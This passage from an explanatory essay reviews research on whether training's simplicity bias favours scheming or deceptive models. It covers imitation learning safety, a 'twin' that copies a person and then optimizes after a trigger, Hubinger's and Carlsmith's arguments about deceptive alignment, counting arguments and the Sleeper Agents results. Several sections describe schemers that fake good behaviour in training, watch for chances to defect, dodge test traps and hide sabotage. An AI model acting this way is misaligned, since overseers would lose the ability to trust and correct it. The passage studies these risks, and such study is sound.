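Here N is a set of random weights, β controls the amount of noise, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. Larger values of α made the skill harder to recover but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant to relearning the skill as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute. In a more realistic test involving dangerous knowledge, the student's general knowledge score also fell by about 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

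These experiments removed skills, so they do not show that a newly initialized student would fail to pick up a hidden disposition. If the disposition affects the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, as the denial of facts apparently did, the student may learn it from those answers whatever its initial weights.

### The prior of a pretrained model

Random weights have practically no chance of producing fluent text, let alone fluent denials of historical facts, so P(f) is close to zero for any rule that a language model might learn from its teacher. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model starts from one particular setting, θ₀. A rough counterpart of the prior for this case would be

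P(f | θ₀) = the probability that θ₀ plus a small random change computes f

Like P(f), this prior influences which rule a model learns when two rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, but it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that already represents owls and preferences needs only a small change to prefer owls, while a randomly initialized network would first have to learn to represent both.

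Pretraining changes what a student can acquire. Tang and colleagues distilled between versions of Pythia saved at different points in its 143,000 steps of pretraining. Students saved after 2,000 steps acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but those saved after 8,000 steps or more acquired the preference even from teachers saved after only 2,000.

The content of the pretraining data can also affect how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had two acceptable kinds of answer, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They then fine-tuned the models to give misaligned answers on one subject. Raising the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the rate of misaligned answers on other subjects in the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but hardly changed it in the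 easiest.

The measurements on seven-switch networks therefore don't apply directly to an imitator that starts as a pretrained language model. A rule that few random weight settings produce may be a small step from the imitator's starting weights, θ₀. More training would not necessarily remove the effect of those starting weights. With a good training recipe, the scale of an image network's starting weights can stop mattering, but the student that started as a bilingual model matched its English-only teacher almost perfectly and still kept its initial advantage in Korean.

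## Imitating a person: comparing program lengths

A pretrained language model has learned much about how people write and respond. If a developer trains it to imitate a particular person, the simplest solution might be to use that knowledge directly, which would favour a faithful copy. A researcher working under Hubinger's guidance explored this possibility on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, by comparing the length of program each kind of imitator would need.

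### What counts as myopic

The analysis compares myopic imitators, which reproduce a person's response without weighing its later consequences, with imitators that have long-term aims. The person may plan far ahead, so the imitator may have to model that planning. An imitator of a chess player, for example, might work out which moves the player would consider and what the player would expect to follow from each. It is still myopic if it then outputs the move the player would most likely make, but not if it chooses a move for the sake of what happens later.

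To make this precise, the researcher looks at every point where the program picks one of several candidates. If the chosen candidate could become the program's own output, the choice must not depend directly on long-term consequences. Choices inside the model of the person are exempt. Applying this definition requires examining the program's computation, not just its outputs. It also requires a clear line between candidate answers and other information, and a real network might not have one.

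### What it costs to call a function

The comparison assumes that pretraining gives the network a world model, a collection of reusable functions that describe how the world works. Training on the imitation task then adds a program that calls these functions, and an interpreter inside the network runs it. Because the world model is already in place, only the added program counts toward the length. The comparison also assumes that training picks at random among the programs that reproduce the training data perfectly, within generous limits on length and running time, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being picked.

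The researcher supports the halving with a rough analogy. The probability that a string of N random bits contains a particular sequence of k bits is about N / 2ᵏ, as long as k is well above log₂ N. N is the same for every candidate program, so it cancels in the ratio of any two programs' probabilities.

Calling a function means writing its name, and an efficient program gives short names to the functions it uses most. The cost in bits of calling a function x is therefore about

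−log₂ (occurrences of x / occurrences of all names)

Suppose the network's program contains a million function names, counting repeats. If a function's name appears 1,000 times, each appearance takes about 10 bits, while a name that appears only once takes about 20. These counts are of appearances in the program's text, not of how often the function runs or comes up in the training data. A more efficient program would also use context, since some names often follow others. The number of bits for a name would then be −log₂ of its probability given the names before it.

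People are a prominent part of the world that a language model learns to predict, so its world model presumably includes a function for how a person responds to something. An imitator could then be very short:

humanResponse(context, person, input)

At 15 bits per name, this program takes 60 bits. Adding details about the person that the world model lacks would make it longer, but the imitator would not have to build a model of human behaviour from scratch.

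The simplicity of an imitator therefore depends partly on the pretraining data. In a strong version of this idea, doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens the concept's name by one bit. The researcher doubts this, but finds it more plausible if the new examples must use the concept in new ways, because varied uses require more code that refers to it.

Pretraining data could include descriptions of the imitators themselves. If an algorithm is among the trillion most notable things in the world model, about 40 bits are enough to point to it, even if writing it out would take 60. Describing an algorithm online might therefore make a future network more likely to use it. The researcher worried that describing imitators that have long-term aims could remove the myopic ones' advantage, so he or she put the detailed comparison in a separate document that simple web crawlers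 would not find. The post itself gives the method and the main conclusions.

### Paying for mistakes

The analysis requires every program to reproduce the training answers exactly, so an imitator that gets some of them wrong has to store corrections, like the list of exceptions in a two-part code. Suppose a 60-bit imitator gets 20 of 10,000 answers wrong. Listing which 20 takes about 205 bits. If storing each correct answer takes another 30 bits, the corrections take 805 bits and the total is 865. An error-free program shorter than 865 bits would be more likely than the corrected imitator, even if it had very different aims.

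The researcher does not let programs compress their corrections. A pattern that compressed them well would amount to another algorithm with its own way of generalizing, and that algorithm could be the goal-directed kind the developer wanted to avoid. So it is not enough to make a network use a safe but inaccurate imitator, because an unsafe algorithm might supply the corrections.

This rule keeps the candidates separate, but a learner that favoured short programs would not follow it. Such a learner would combine a rough imitator with a clever method of correction rather than with a long list. The comparison therefore identifies the shortest pure strategy, but the shortest program overall might be a mixture.

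### Two short imitators, one of them unfaithful

Among the algorithms the researcher analysed, myopic imitators usually did best. One of the two leading algorithms imitates the person straightforwardly and seems to have good properties. It is sometimes at a disadvantage because it cannot exploit differences between the training score and what the score is supposed to measure. For example, if the records contained systematic copying errors, a program aimed at the score could reproduce them, while a program that predicted the person would need extra code to account for them.

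The other leading candidate is a program that predicts the training set. It is also myopic, meaning it has no long-term aims, but it generalizes very badly in some cases. For example, it might give a strange answer to a question that the person would find easy but that could never have appeared in the training set. It would then be a stand-in for the person, not a faithful copy.

The researcher is "quite confident" that the assumptions do not hold for current deep learning systems, which seem to rely more on circuits and interpolation than on programs of this type. The researcher considers the method the main value of the work. Even if the assumptions held, small errors in the estimated lengths would greatly change the results. If the estimate for each of four names were off by three bits in the same direction, the program's probability would change by a factor of about 4,000. The lengths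 also depend on the network's internal language, which nobody has measured.

### Is optimizing simpler than copying?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) suggests that a simplicity bias could work against faithful imitation. He observes that human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model with this bias should learn something close to the person's planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a slightly wrong planner may pursue goals that the person does not have. For instance, the person might plan only for a limited period, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

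The limit takes some space to describe. A planner that looks H days ahead chooses the action that maximizes

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H

where u₁ is how good the result is on the first day, u₂ on the second, and so on. A planner that adds up all future days does not need to store H. If this saves 10 bits, the unlimited planner starts out about 1,000 times as likely.

As with shortcuts, only examples on which the two planners' predictions differ can reverse these odds. Suppose the person sometimes skips repairs that would pay off only after H days. If the limited planner gives each skip a probability of 90% and the unlimited planner gives it 10%, each skip provides about 3.2 bits of evidence for the limited planner, so four skips outweigh the 10 bits.

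Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. An imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and developers could restrict the model to rule out planning. In a later online discussion, Krueger said the main concern was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning by most reasonable measures. A human planner uses shortcuts, forgets things and gives up early, and an accurate program has to describe all of that.

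### The imitator as a poor imitation

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that an advanced imitator could tell human planning from optimal planning. They first consider the worst outcome, in which an imitator takes control and lets humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Such an imitator would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", whereas training pushes a model towards being hard to distinguish from a human.

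They then restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They object that the imitator has to explain the whole dataset. Even if every recorded action in a few situations happened to be optimal, a program that acted optimally in those few and like a human in the rest would be more cumbersome than one that acted like a human throughout. It is also unclear how a developer could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, since people generally can't recognize them.

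This is a strong reply to the idea of an imitator that plans optimally everywhere. Ordinary human mistakes in the training data are enough to rule it out, even if the data include no opportunity to take over the world. Whenever the person overlooks a better option, the optimal planner predicts the wrong action and needs a correction, which adds to the length of its program. The reply is less decisive against Krueger's original example, because a planner with human abilities and no time limit could make nearly all the same mistakes as the person.

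In the online discussion, Krueger called a similar point a very good argument, but was thinking of a neural network that learns in stages. Such a network might learn to plan first and later add the limits and habits that make planning human, leaving a dangerous period in between. This idea gets some support from the proof that SGD can learn a shortcut first and then make little progress on the correct rule, although the proof concerns a much simpler task. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced algorithm to make the final adjustment if a slightly different explanation fits the data better. That adjustment still requires data on which the two explanations differ.

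Their opening argument also extrapolates beyond the data. A critic who agreed with their conclusion pointed out online that no human has had the ability to take control of humanity, so there is no historical evidence of what people would do with it. Another participant replied that most people have little desire for so much power and that a good imitator would share this restraint. Both were extrapolating. If an imitator ever had abilities that no person has had, no record of human behaviour could confirm that it was a faithful copy, even if it was.

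Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that contains both a model of the person and an agent with its own goal. The agent passes on the model's answers during training so that it can act differently later. Until then, it always makes the same choice, so a constant could replace it with less code. Any common preference for simplicity should favour the constant. Cohen and Hutter do not consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the architecture.

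### A twin that waits

The same two researchers helped to show that an imitator can never completely rule out a program that copies a person for now and optimizes later. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the person and gives each one a prior probability that halves with every bit of length. For each model, they construct a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time. After that, the twin acts to maximize a goal U. It is longer than the original by at most

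Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the goal and the event. The number s is a required input to the twin's search for a good plan, and d covers a few lines of general code.

The table compares the twin with the two programs in Krueger's dispute with Cohen and Hutter. L is the length of the model of the person.

| Program | In situations like those on record | After event E | Length |
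|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the person | acts like the person | acts like the person | L |
| Optimal planner | differs whenever the person makes a mistake | optimizes | perhaps below L, plus corrections |
| Twin | acts like the person | optimizes | up to L + Δ |

Until E happens, the twin and the original fit every example equally well, so more data from before E cannot change their relative odds. If Δ is 100 bits, the twin's probability is at least about 8 × 10⁻³¹ times the original's. This is far too little to matter if the imitator only samples its actions, which agrees with Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitation is probably safe.

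The danger arises when a developer uses the imitator to restrain a second system. After training a language model to predict text, developers often train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's actions would provide, on average, that they did not come from the original. Switching to the twin's behaviour adds at most about Δ bits to the divergence in total, no matter how long the new model acts that way, because once the behaviour has begun, the original model comes to predict more of it.

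E has to be an event that has never happened before. A larger dataset helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest remaining one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

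They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the model played a teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The unmodified model played both the student and the imitator. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the imitator to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, about 14 or 29 bits.

With the larger budget, 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned half of the maximum reward because an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the nats needed for silence were used at the start of the conversation, and staying silent after that took few more. With the smaller budget, 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. Another language model judged the unmodified teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat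 teacher in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the new teacher was further from real human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator allows simple behaviour that people would not show. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test whether optimal behaviour tends to be simple, because silence would have been simple whatever the reward.

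The theorem compares a twin with its own original, so it does not show that a complete model of the person is the shortest program that fits the data. A complete model covers how the person would react to events that never occurred in training, and those parts do not improve the fit. A rougher model might fit the records just as well with fewer bits, and its twin might also be shorter than the complete model. Pretraining could reverse this order if the world model already describes how people react to a wide range of events, because calling that description may take fewer bits than writing a rough substitute.

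### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could avoid acting on a guess by asking the person when its plausible models disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator takes the first action 40% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks the person the remaining 30% of the time.

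If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the person would never take. A twin in the set would make no difference until E happened, and then the disagreement would lead the imitator to ask for help. The researchers proved a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. Requests for help also become rare over time.

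In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent, one of which was correct. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it consulted the agent an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee requires the correct model to be among the candidates, and a parameter α sets how improbable a model can be and still be included. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the correct model's prior probability. If a 60-bit call to a world model described the person correctly, that prior would be about 10⁻¹⁸. If the description took a million bits, α would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the imitator might have to consider a vast number of rival models. Nobody yet knows how to approximate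 this method for a large language model.

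## Would a simplicity bias favour schemers?

The twin in Cohen and colleagues' proof contains a complete model of the person and a second goal to switch to later, so it takes extra bits to specify. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) considers a schemer that has only its own goal and works out from its knowledge of the world that behaving well in training is the best way to achieve it. Hubinger thinks this schemer could be simpler than an honest model because it doesn't have to store the developer's goal as its own.

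The argument that training would therefore tend to produce schemers has five premises:

1. An honest model and a schemer can behave identically throughout training.
2. Among models that behave identically in training, training favours the one with the shortest description.
3. A capable model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and honest models and schemers differ only in the goal.
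4. The shortest goal that leads to scheming is shorter than the shortest goal that leads to honest good behaviour.
5. The extra reasoning that scheming requires does not cancel this advantage.

Hubinger's best guess is that training pushes models towards scheming. But Hubinger calls the comparison a simplified story and expects real models to be messier.

### Three reasons for the same behaviour

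Hubinger assumes training examples so varied that only a model that fully understands what the developer wants can do well on them. In the coin game, for instance, the developer would keep moving the coin until running to the right no longer worked. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly in training.

| Model | What its goal has to specify | What it works out while running |
|---|---|---|
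| Internally aligned | everything the developer wants | how to achieve it |
| Corrigibly aligned | how to find out what the developer wants | what the developer wants, and how to achieve it |
| Schemer | anything it could want in the long run | that it should behave well for now, what the developer wants, and how to achieve it |

Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do what the text says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell.

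All three models need to understand the world and make plans, so Hubinger compares only the lengths of their goals. The internally aligned model's goal gets longer as the developer's wishes become more complicated. The corrigibly aligned model can use a shorter description, such as "whatever this person says", but the description has to pick out the right thing in every training situation. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but if a human is there when it hatches, it needs a better description of her.

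The schemer's goal can be as short as "gold coins, for ever". A model with a long-term goal like this that understands how training works will conclude that it should do whatever training rewards. It reaches this conclusion as it runs, so the conclusion doesn't have to be stored in its weights. Its goal therefore stays the same length however complicated the developer's wishes are.

This advantage is smallest for a pure imitator. Hubinger considers scheming less likely in a language model trained only to predict text, because "predict the next word" is already a very short goal. The risk increases if the developer then trains the model on a more complicated goal, such as winning human approval.

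Hubinger also argues that training could produce a schemer if the result depends on the path training takes. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going to the right. Correcting these substitutes, or replacing them with an exact description of what the developer wants, takes many small steps that each improve performance only slightly. Changing the goal from "coins in this game" to "coins for ever" might take only one. If the model already understands training, it would then behave perfectly at once, and there would be no further pressure on its goal to change. The argument requires that training can easily make this change of goal, but not that the finished schemer is simpler than an honest model.

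Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the training path matters little, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling favour the same functions. That evidence concerned image labels rather than goals, and it has weakened since 2022, because Peleg and Hein found large differences between the two methods on small training sets.

### Simple, or only probable?

Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that people in this debate use "simple" in several senses. Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by how long its algorithm would be if written as a program in a language such as Python. As with Kolmogorov complexity, that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode the algorithm. Training might favour algorithms that use few parameters, because the network can use the rest for something else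 that earns reward.

Carlsmith warns against using "simple" in a third sense, to mean just "probable". Suppose a detective has a thousand equally likely suspects, half of them men. "The murderer is a man" is then more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call it simpler for that reason. But this doesn't make any man on the list a simpler person than the other suspects. Similarly, there may be many possible schemers even if none has a shorter algorithm than an honest model. It is circular to call schemers simple because they are numerous and then conclude that they are probable because they are simple.

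Carlsmith suspects that the upper bound on P(f) has a similar weakness. Its proof gives short code words to the functions that random weights often produce, so frequent functions have short descriptions almost by definition. Carlsmith finds the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity more informative, since that measure doesn't depend on the network.

It is also unclear why a simplicity bias would apply to goals. A bias towards simple rules helps a network make predictions because many patterns in the world are simple. But as Carlsmith notes, there is usually no comparable "true goal" for a model to discover, so this reason doesn't apply to goals. The bias might still affect goals, whether or not it is useful for them, if it comes from the way weights produce functions.

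### Pointing to a goal

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Even a schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save no more than about a millionth of the model's parameters.

The real saving should be smaller still, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. All the models already contain the concept, so only the added complexity of making it the goal matters. A goal could be a short pointer into the world model, meaning something like "pursue that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both doesn't obviously need more brain capacity to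 pursue one than the other.

Pointers could still differ in length. Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. If the intended goal is at position 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100, the schemer's pointer is about 7 bits shorter. Carlsmith considers this the best version of the simplicity argument, because a schemer can use whichever long-term goal has the shortest pointer, while an honest model has far fewer goals to choose from.

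Carlsmith also estimates an upper limit for this saving. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a model can give each one a different 50-bit label. If the intended goal's label is about average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a steering vector could make a Qwen model prefer cats but not frogs, so some preferences may be harder to install than others even when a model knows both concepts. This is evidence against assuming that every pointer is equally long, though the experiments don't measure length in bits, and a preference for an animal is far from a long-term plan.

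The lengths may also depend on what training makes prominent. In the analysis of myopic imitators, frequently used functions had short names. The developer's wishes come up constantly in training, so pointers to those wishes could be short too. Suppose, as Carlsmith does, that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. If prominence didn't matter, the argument would imply that training produces models with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the path of training probably matters.

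### What scheming costs

A schemer has to do some reasoning that an honest model can skip. In Carlsmith's account, it must first conclude that doing well in training serves its goal. It must also keep checking whether it could safely stop pretending, while people try to trick it with false opportunities. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide that too. Carlsmith thinks the first step is fairly easy, but compares the checking to planning a crime in a police state that constantly sets traps.

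To compare this cost with the saving from a simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in a row for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, scheming uses at least 0.1% of the available computation. A goal that is a million parameters shorter saves 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning matters more, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The calculation treats equal percentages of computation and parameters as equally valuable, without showing that they are.

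Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in an online discussion that a model might not need to repeat the extra reasoning each time. It could work out once that it should play along and then remember the conclusion, which would spread the computation over a long training period. Other participants doubted that SGD would store the conclusion. Carlsmith adds that if it did, training might keep the stored rule "do well in training" and discard the goal that led to it. The result of checking for an opportunity to defect is harder to store, because it can change.

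Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can rely on a preference for speed. In an experiment with translation models of different sizes, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. Hubinger concludes that choosing the fastest model that fits leads to poor generalization. But a smaller network also limits how long a description can be, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of speed from that of simplicity.

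Scheming could be slower in another way. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks and one who only wants the money at the end. The first would probably learn more small habits that make the work go well. An honest model might have the same advantage over a schemer, though Carlsmith gives this argument little weight.

### When a tiny share matters

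Ngo also objected more generally that a very capable model knows so many facts that the difference between an honest model and a schemer would be a tiny part of its total complexity. Ngo thought it would be hard for a simplicity bias to remove a rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover" without also removing most of the model's knowledge.

If each extra bit halves a model's probability, however, the size of the whole model makes no difference. Suppose an honest model and a schemer share W bits, and their goals take h and s bits. The odds in favour of the schemer are then

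2^−(W + s) / 2^−(W + h) = 2^(h − s)

W cancels, so only the difference between the goals counts. The table assumes a trillion-bit model and a schemer with the shorter goal.

| Bits saved by the schemer | Share of the model | Odds in favour of the schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹¹ | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |

Hubinger uses differences of 10 and 10,000 bits to illustrate how hard the problem might be. Developers might overcome 10 bits with a modest change to training, while 10,000 could require a completely different method. Carlsmith's upper limit is 50 bits. Under this prior, that difference could make a schemer overwhelmingly likely, even though it is only one twenty-billionth of the model.

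Ngo's objection is much stronger if training follows some other rule. For example, if a model's probability fell with the square of its total length, saving 50 bits out of a trillion would improve the schemer's odds by only one part in ten billion. The measured prior for seven-switch networks does fall roughly exponentially with complexity, but those functions take at most 128 bits to write out, so the measurements can't show whether 50 bits would still matter in a trillion-bit model.

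Tiny differences in performance would matter just as much to an ideal Bayesian learner. If scheming made a model's predictions worse by an average of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per token, a trillion tokens of training data would provide 50 bits of evidence against it, enough to cancel the largest saving Carlsmith allows. SGD takes noisy steps and stops early, so it might not respond to either difference. Carlsmith thinks both could easily be lost in the noise, in which case neither simplicity nor speed would help us much in predicting whether a model will scheme.

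Whether training could remove a scheming rule depends less on the rule's size than on whether the model uses it. Weight decay could erase an unused takeover rule but keep useful facts, because training keeps restoring the weights that improve performance. But a schemer might not need a separate rule. It could use the same planning to behave well in training and to decide when to stop behaving well, and it would use that planning all the time.

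*Inductive biases stick around* also argues that simplicity still matters as models become more powerful. Larger models have more parameters, but the post suggests they may be simpler by other measures if one ignores the noise in their weights.

### Counting schemers

Hubinger's talk also includes a quicker argument. A model can have exactly the developer's goal in essentially one way and can point to that goal in several ways, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Schemers therefore seem to outnumber honest models. Carlsmith gives some weight to a looser version of the argument, that we should take scheming seriously because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

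In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other additions, yet the network learned to add.

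The networks could also represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to find such solutions. These networks had almost perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

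They blame the principle of indifference, the idea that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely unless we have a reason not to. It works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to land on their corners.

In the online discussion that followed, Hubinger agreed that counting functions equally would be a mistake but denied having done so. Hubinger said one should count programs, weighted by a prior, and gave the example of a set of points on a line. A learner could continue the line, or it could memorize the points and do anything elsewhere. There seem to be many more ways to memorize, but a short program for the line also has many versions, because one can add any number of useless bits to it.

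Suppose the line takes 10 bits, while memorizing takes 20 bits plus 5 more to choose one of 32 behaviours elsewhere. A random string of 25 bits produces the line if its first 10 bits are right, which is true of 2¹⁵ strings. It memorizes if its first 20 bits are right, which is true of 2⁵ strings, one for each behaviour. The line is therefore 1,024 times as likely as all the ways of memorizing combined. Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about spare weights in large networks has the same form.

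The same method can favour schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, but "some long-term goal" takes only 20, and any further bits determine which one. Schemers are then 1,024 times as likely as honest models, even if each particular schemer's goal takes 40 bits. If the figures of 20 and 30 were swapped, honest models would have the same advantage. The calculation also assumes that any string of bits specifies a usable long-term goal. If only one string in a thousand specified a goal the model could coherently pursue, schemers would lose almost all of their advantage.

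So Hubinger's answer preserves counting as a method, but it doesn't show that the count favours schemers. Belrose replied that a prior strongly favouring short programs is no longer indifferent, and saw no reason to expect results about such programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger accepted that the assumptions could be wrong and defended the mathematics mainly as a way to avoid mistakes in reasoning.

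### Does a model have a goal to shorten?

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and goals are a way for people to summarize its behaviour. A planner that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for the task at hand.

Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes treatment plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the language model proposed more and more plans, the system would eventually choose one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but it wouldn't start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

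This is a serious objection to comparing goal lengths, but it doesn't rule out scheming. Its critics pointed out that humans don't store their goals in a separate place either, yet they can deceive others for long periods. Carlsmith also doubts that goals are so separate, and notes that the reasoning needed for scheming might then take up parameters of its own. If so, a schemer's shorter goal would not guarantee a shorter model.

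Belrose and Pope add that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically after a subtle sign that it could escape. Their claim about networks fits the evidence that transformers favour low sensitivity, but that evidence comes from transformers with random weights and from small tasks. The language models in the refusal experiments did learn to respond to a two-letter string when this helped them fit their training data. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is very confident given how little is known about these biases in large models.

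### Exceptions do not expose a schemer

In a discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant used the coin game to argue that training works better than the counting argument suggests. Moving the coin in a small share of levels had taught the agent to pursue it, although a vast number of strange rules would also have fit those levels. Another participant replied that the coin agent was far too limited to scheme. A schemer that believed it was still in training would also fetch the coin wherever the coin appeared.

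The main difference between a schemer and the shortcuts in earlier experiments is that a schemer can recognize when it is being trained. A network that recognizes huskies by the snow gets a husky on grass wrong, so training on that example penalizes its rule. A schemer gets right every example it recognizes as part of training, including any the developer adds to expose it. Training can penalize its scheming only on an example that it mistakes for a real opportunity.

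Developers can try to create such examples by giving a model a fake chance to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to catch some early schemers, but worries that training on the results could teach a model to hide better, since making it slightly more cautious may take a smaller change than replacing its goal.

Hubinger cited the Sleeper Agents experiments (2024) as evidence that training doesn't automatically remove deceptive reasoning. The researchers trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and then gave them standard safety training. The bad behaviour tended to survive in the large models but not in the small ones. Critics replied that the researchers had planted the behaviour directly. The result suggests that scheming could persist once a model has learned it, but not that a simplicity bias would produce it.

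### Choosing what to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how often a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how we draw the line. In the same way, the share of possible AI systems that are friendly depends on whether we count goals, programs or weight settings.

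A commenter argued that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous transformer superintelligent, surely only a tiny fraction would make it friendly. The post's author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that this kind of counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers actually train models.

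Drawing a small network's weights at random resolves the paradox for its functions, because it gives each function a definite probability. Researchers could also draw a large transformer's weights at random, but they would still have to decide which goal, if any, each resulting network had. A developer who starts from a pretrained model would also need to count only the goals that a small change to its weights could produce.

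### Which premises the experiments can support

Experiments on functions bear most directly on the premise that training favours short descriptions, and they support it for small networks and simple data, though SGD doesn't sample weights at random and which rules are simple depends on the architecture. The experiments also show that very different rules can fit the same training data, so an honest model and a schemer could plausibly both fit it. If scheming makes a model less accurate in training, researchers could measure the drop from its outputs alone.

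The other premises concern what happens inside a model. The experiments recorded only labels, refusals and answers, so they didn't measure whether a network has a goal separate from its knowledge, or how many bits that goal takes. P(f) also depends only on outputs, so even if the inputs included a real opportunity to defect, the probabilities of the two functions wouldn't show which goals produced them.

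The learning-speed test proposed for the refusal rules could also give a first estimate of how much complexity a goal adds to a model, if researchers trained copies of one pretrained model to pursue different goals. They would still need a way to look inside each copy to check that it had acquired the goal rather than just learned to act as if it had.
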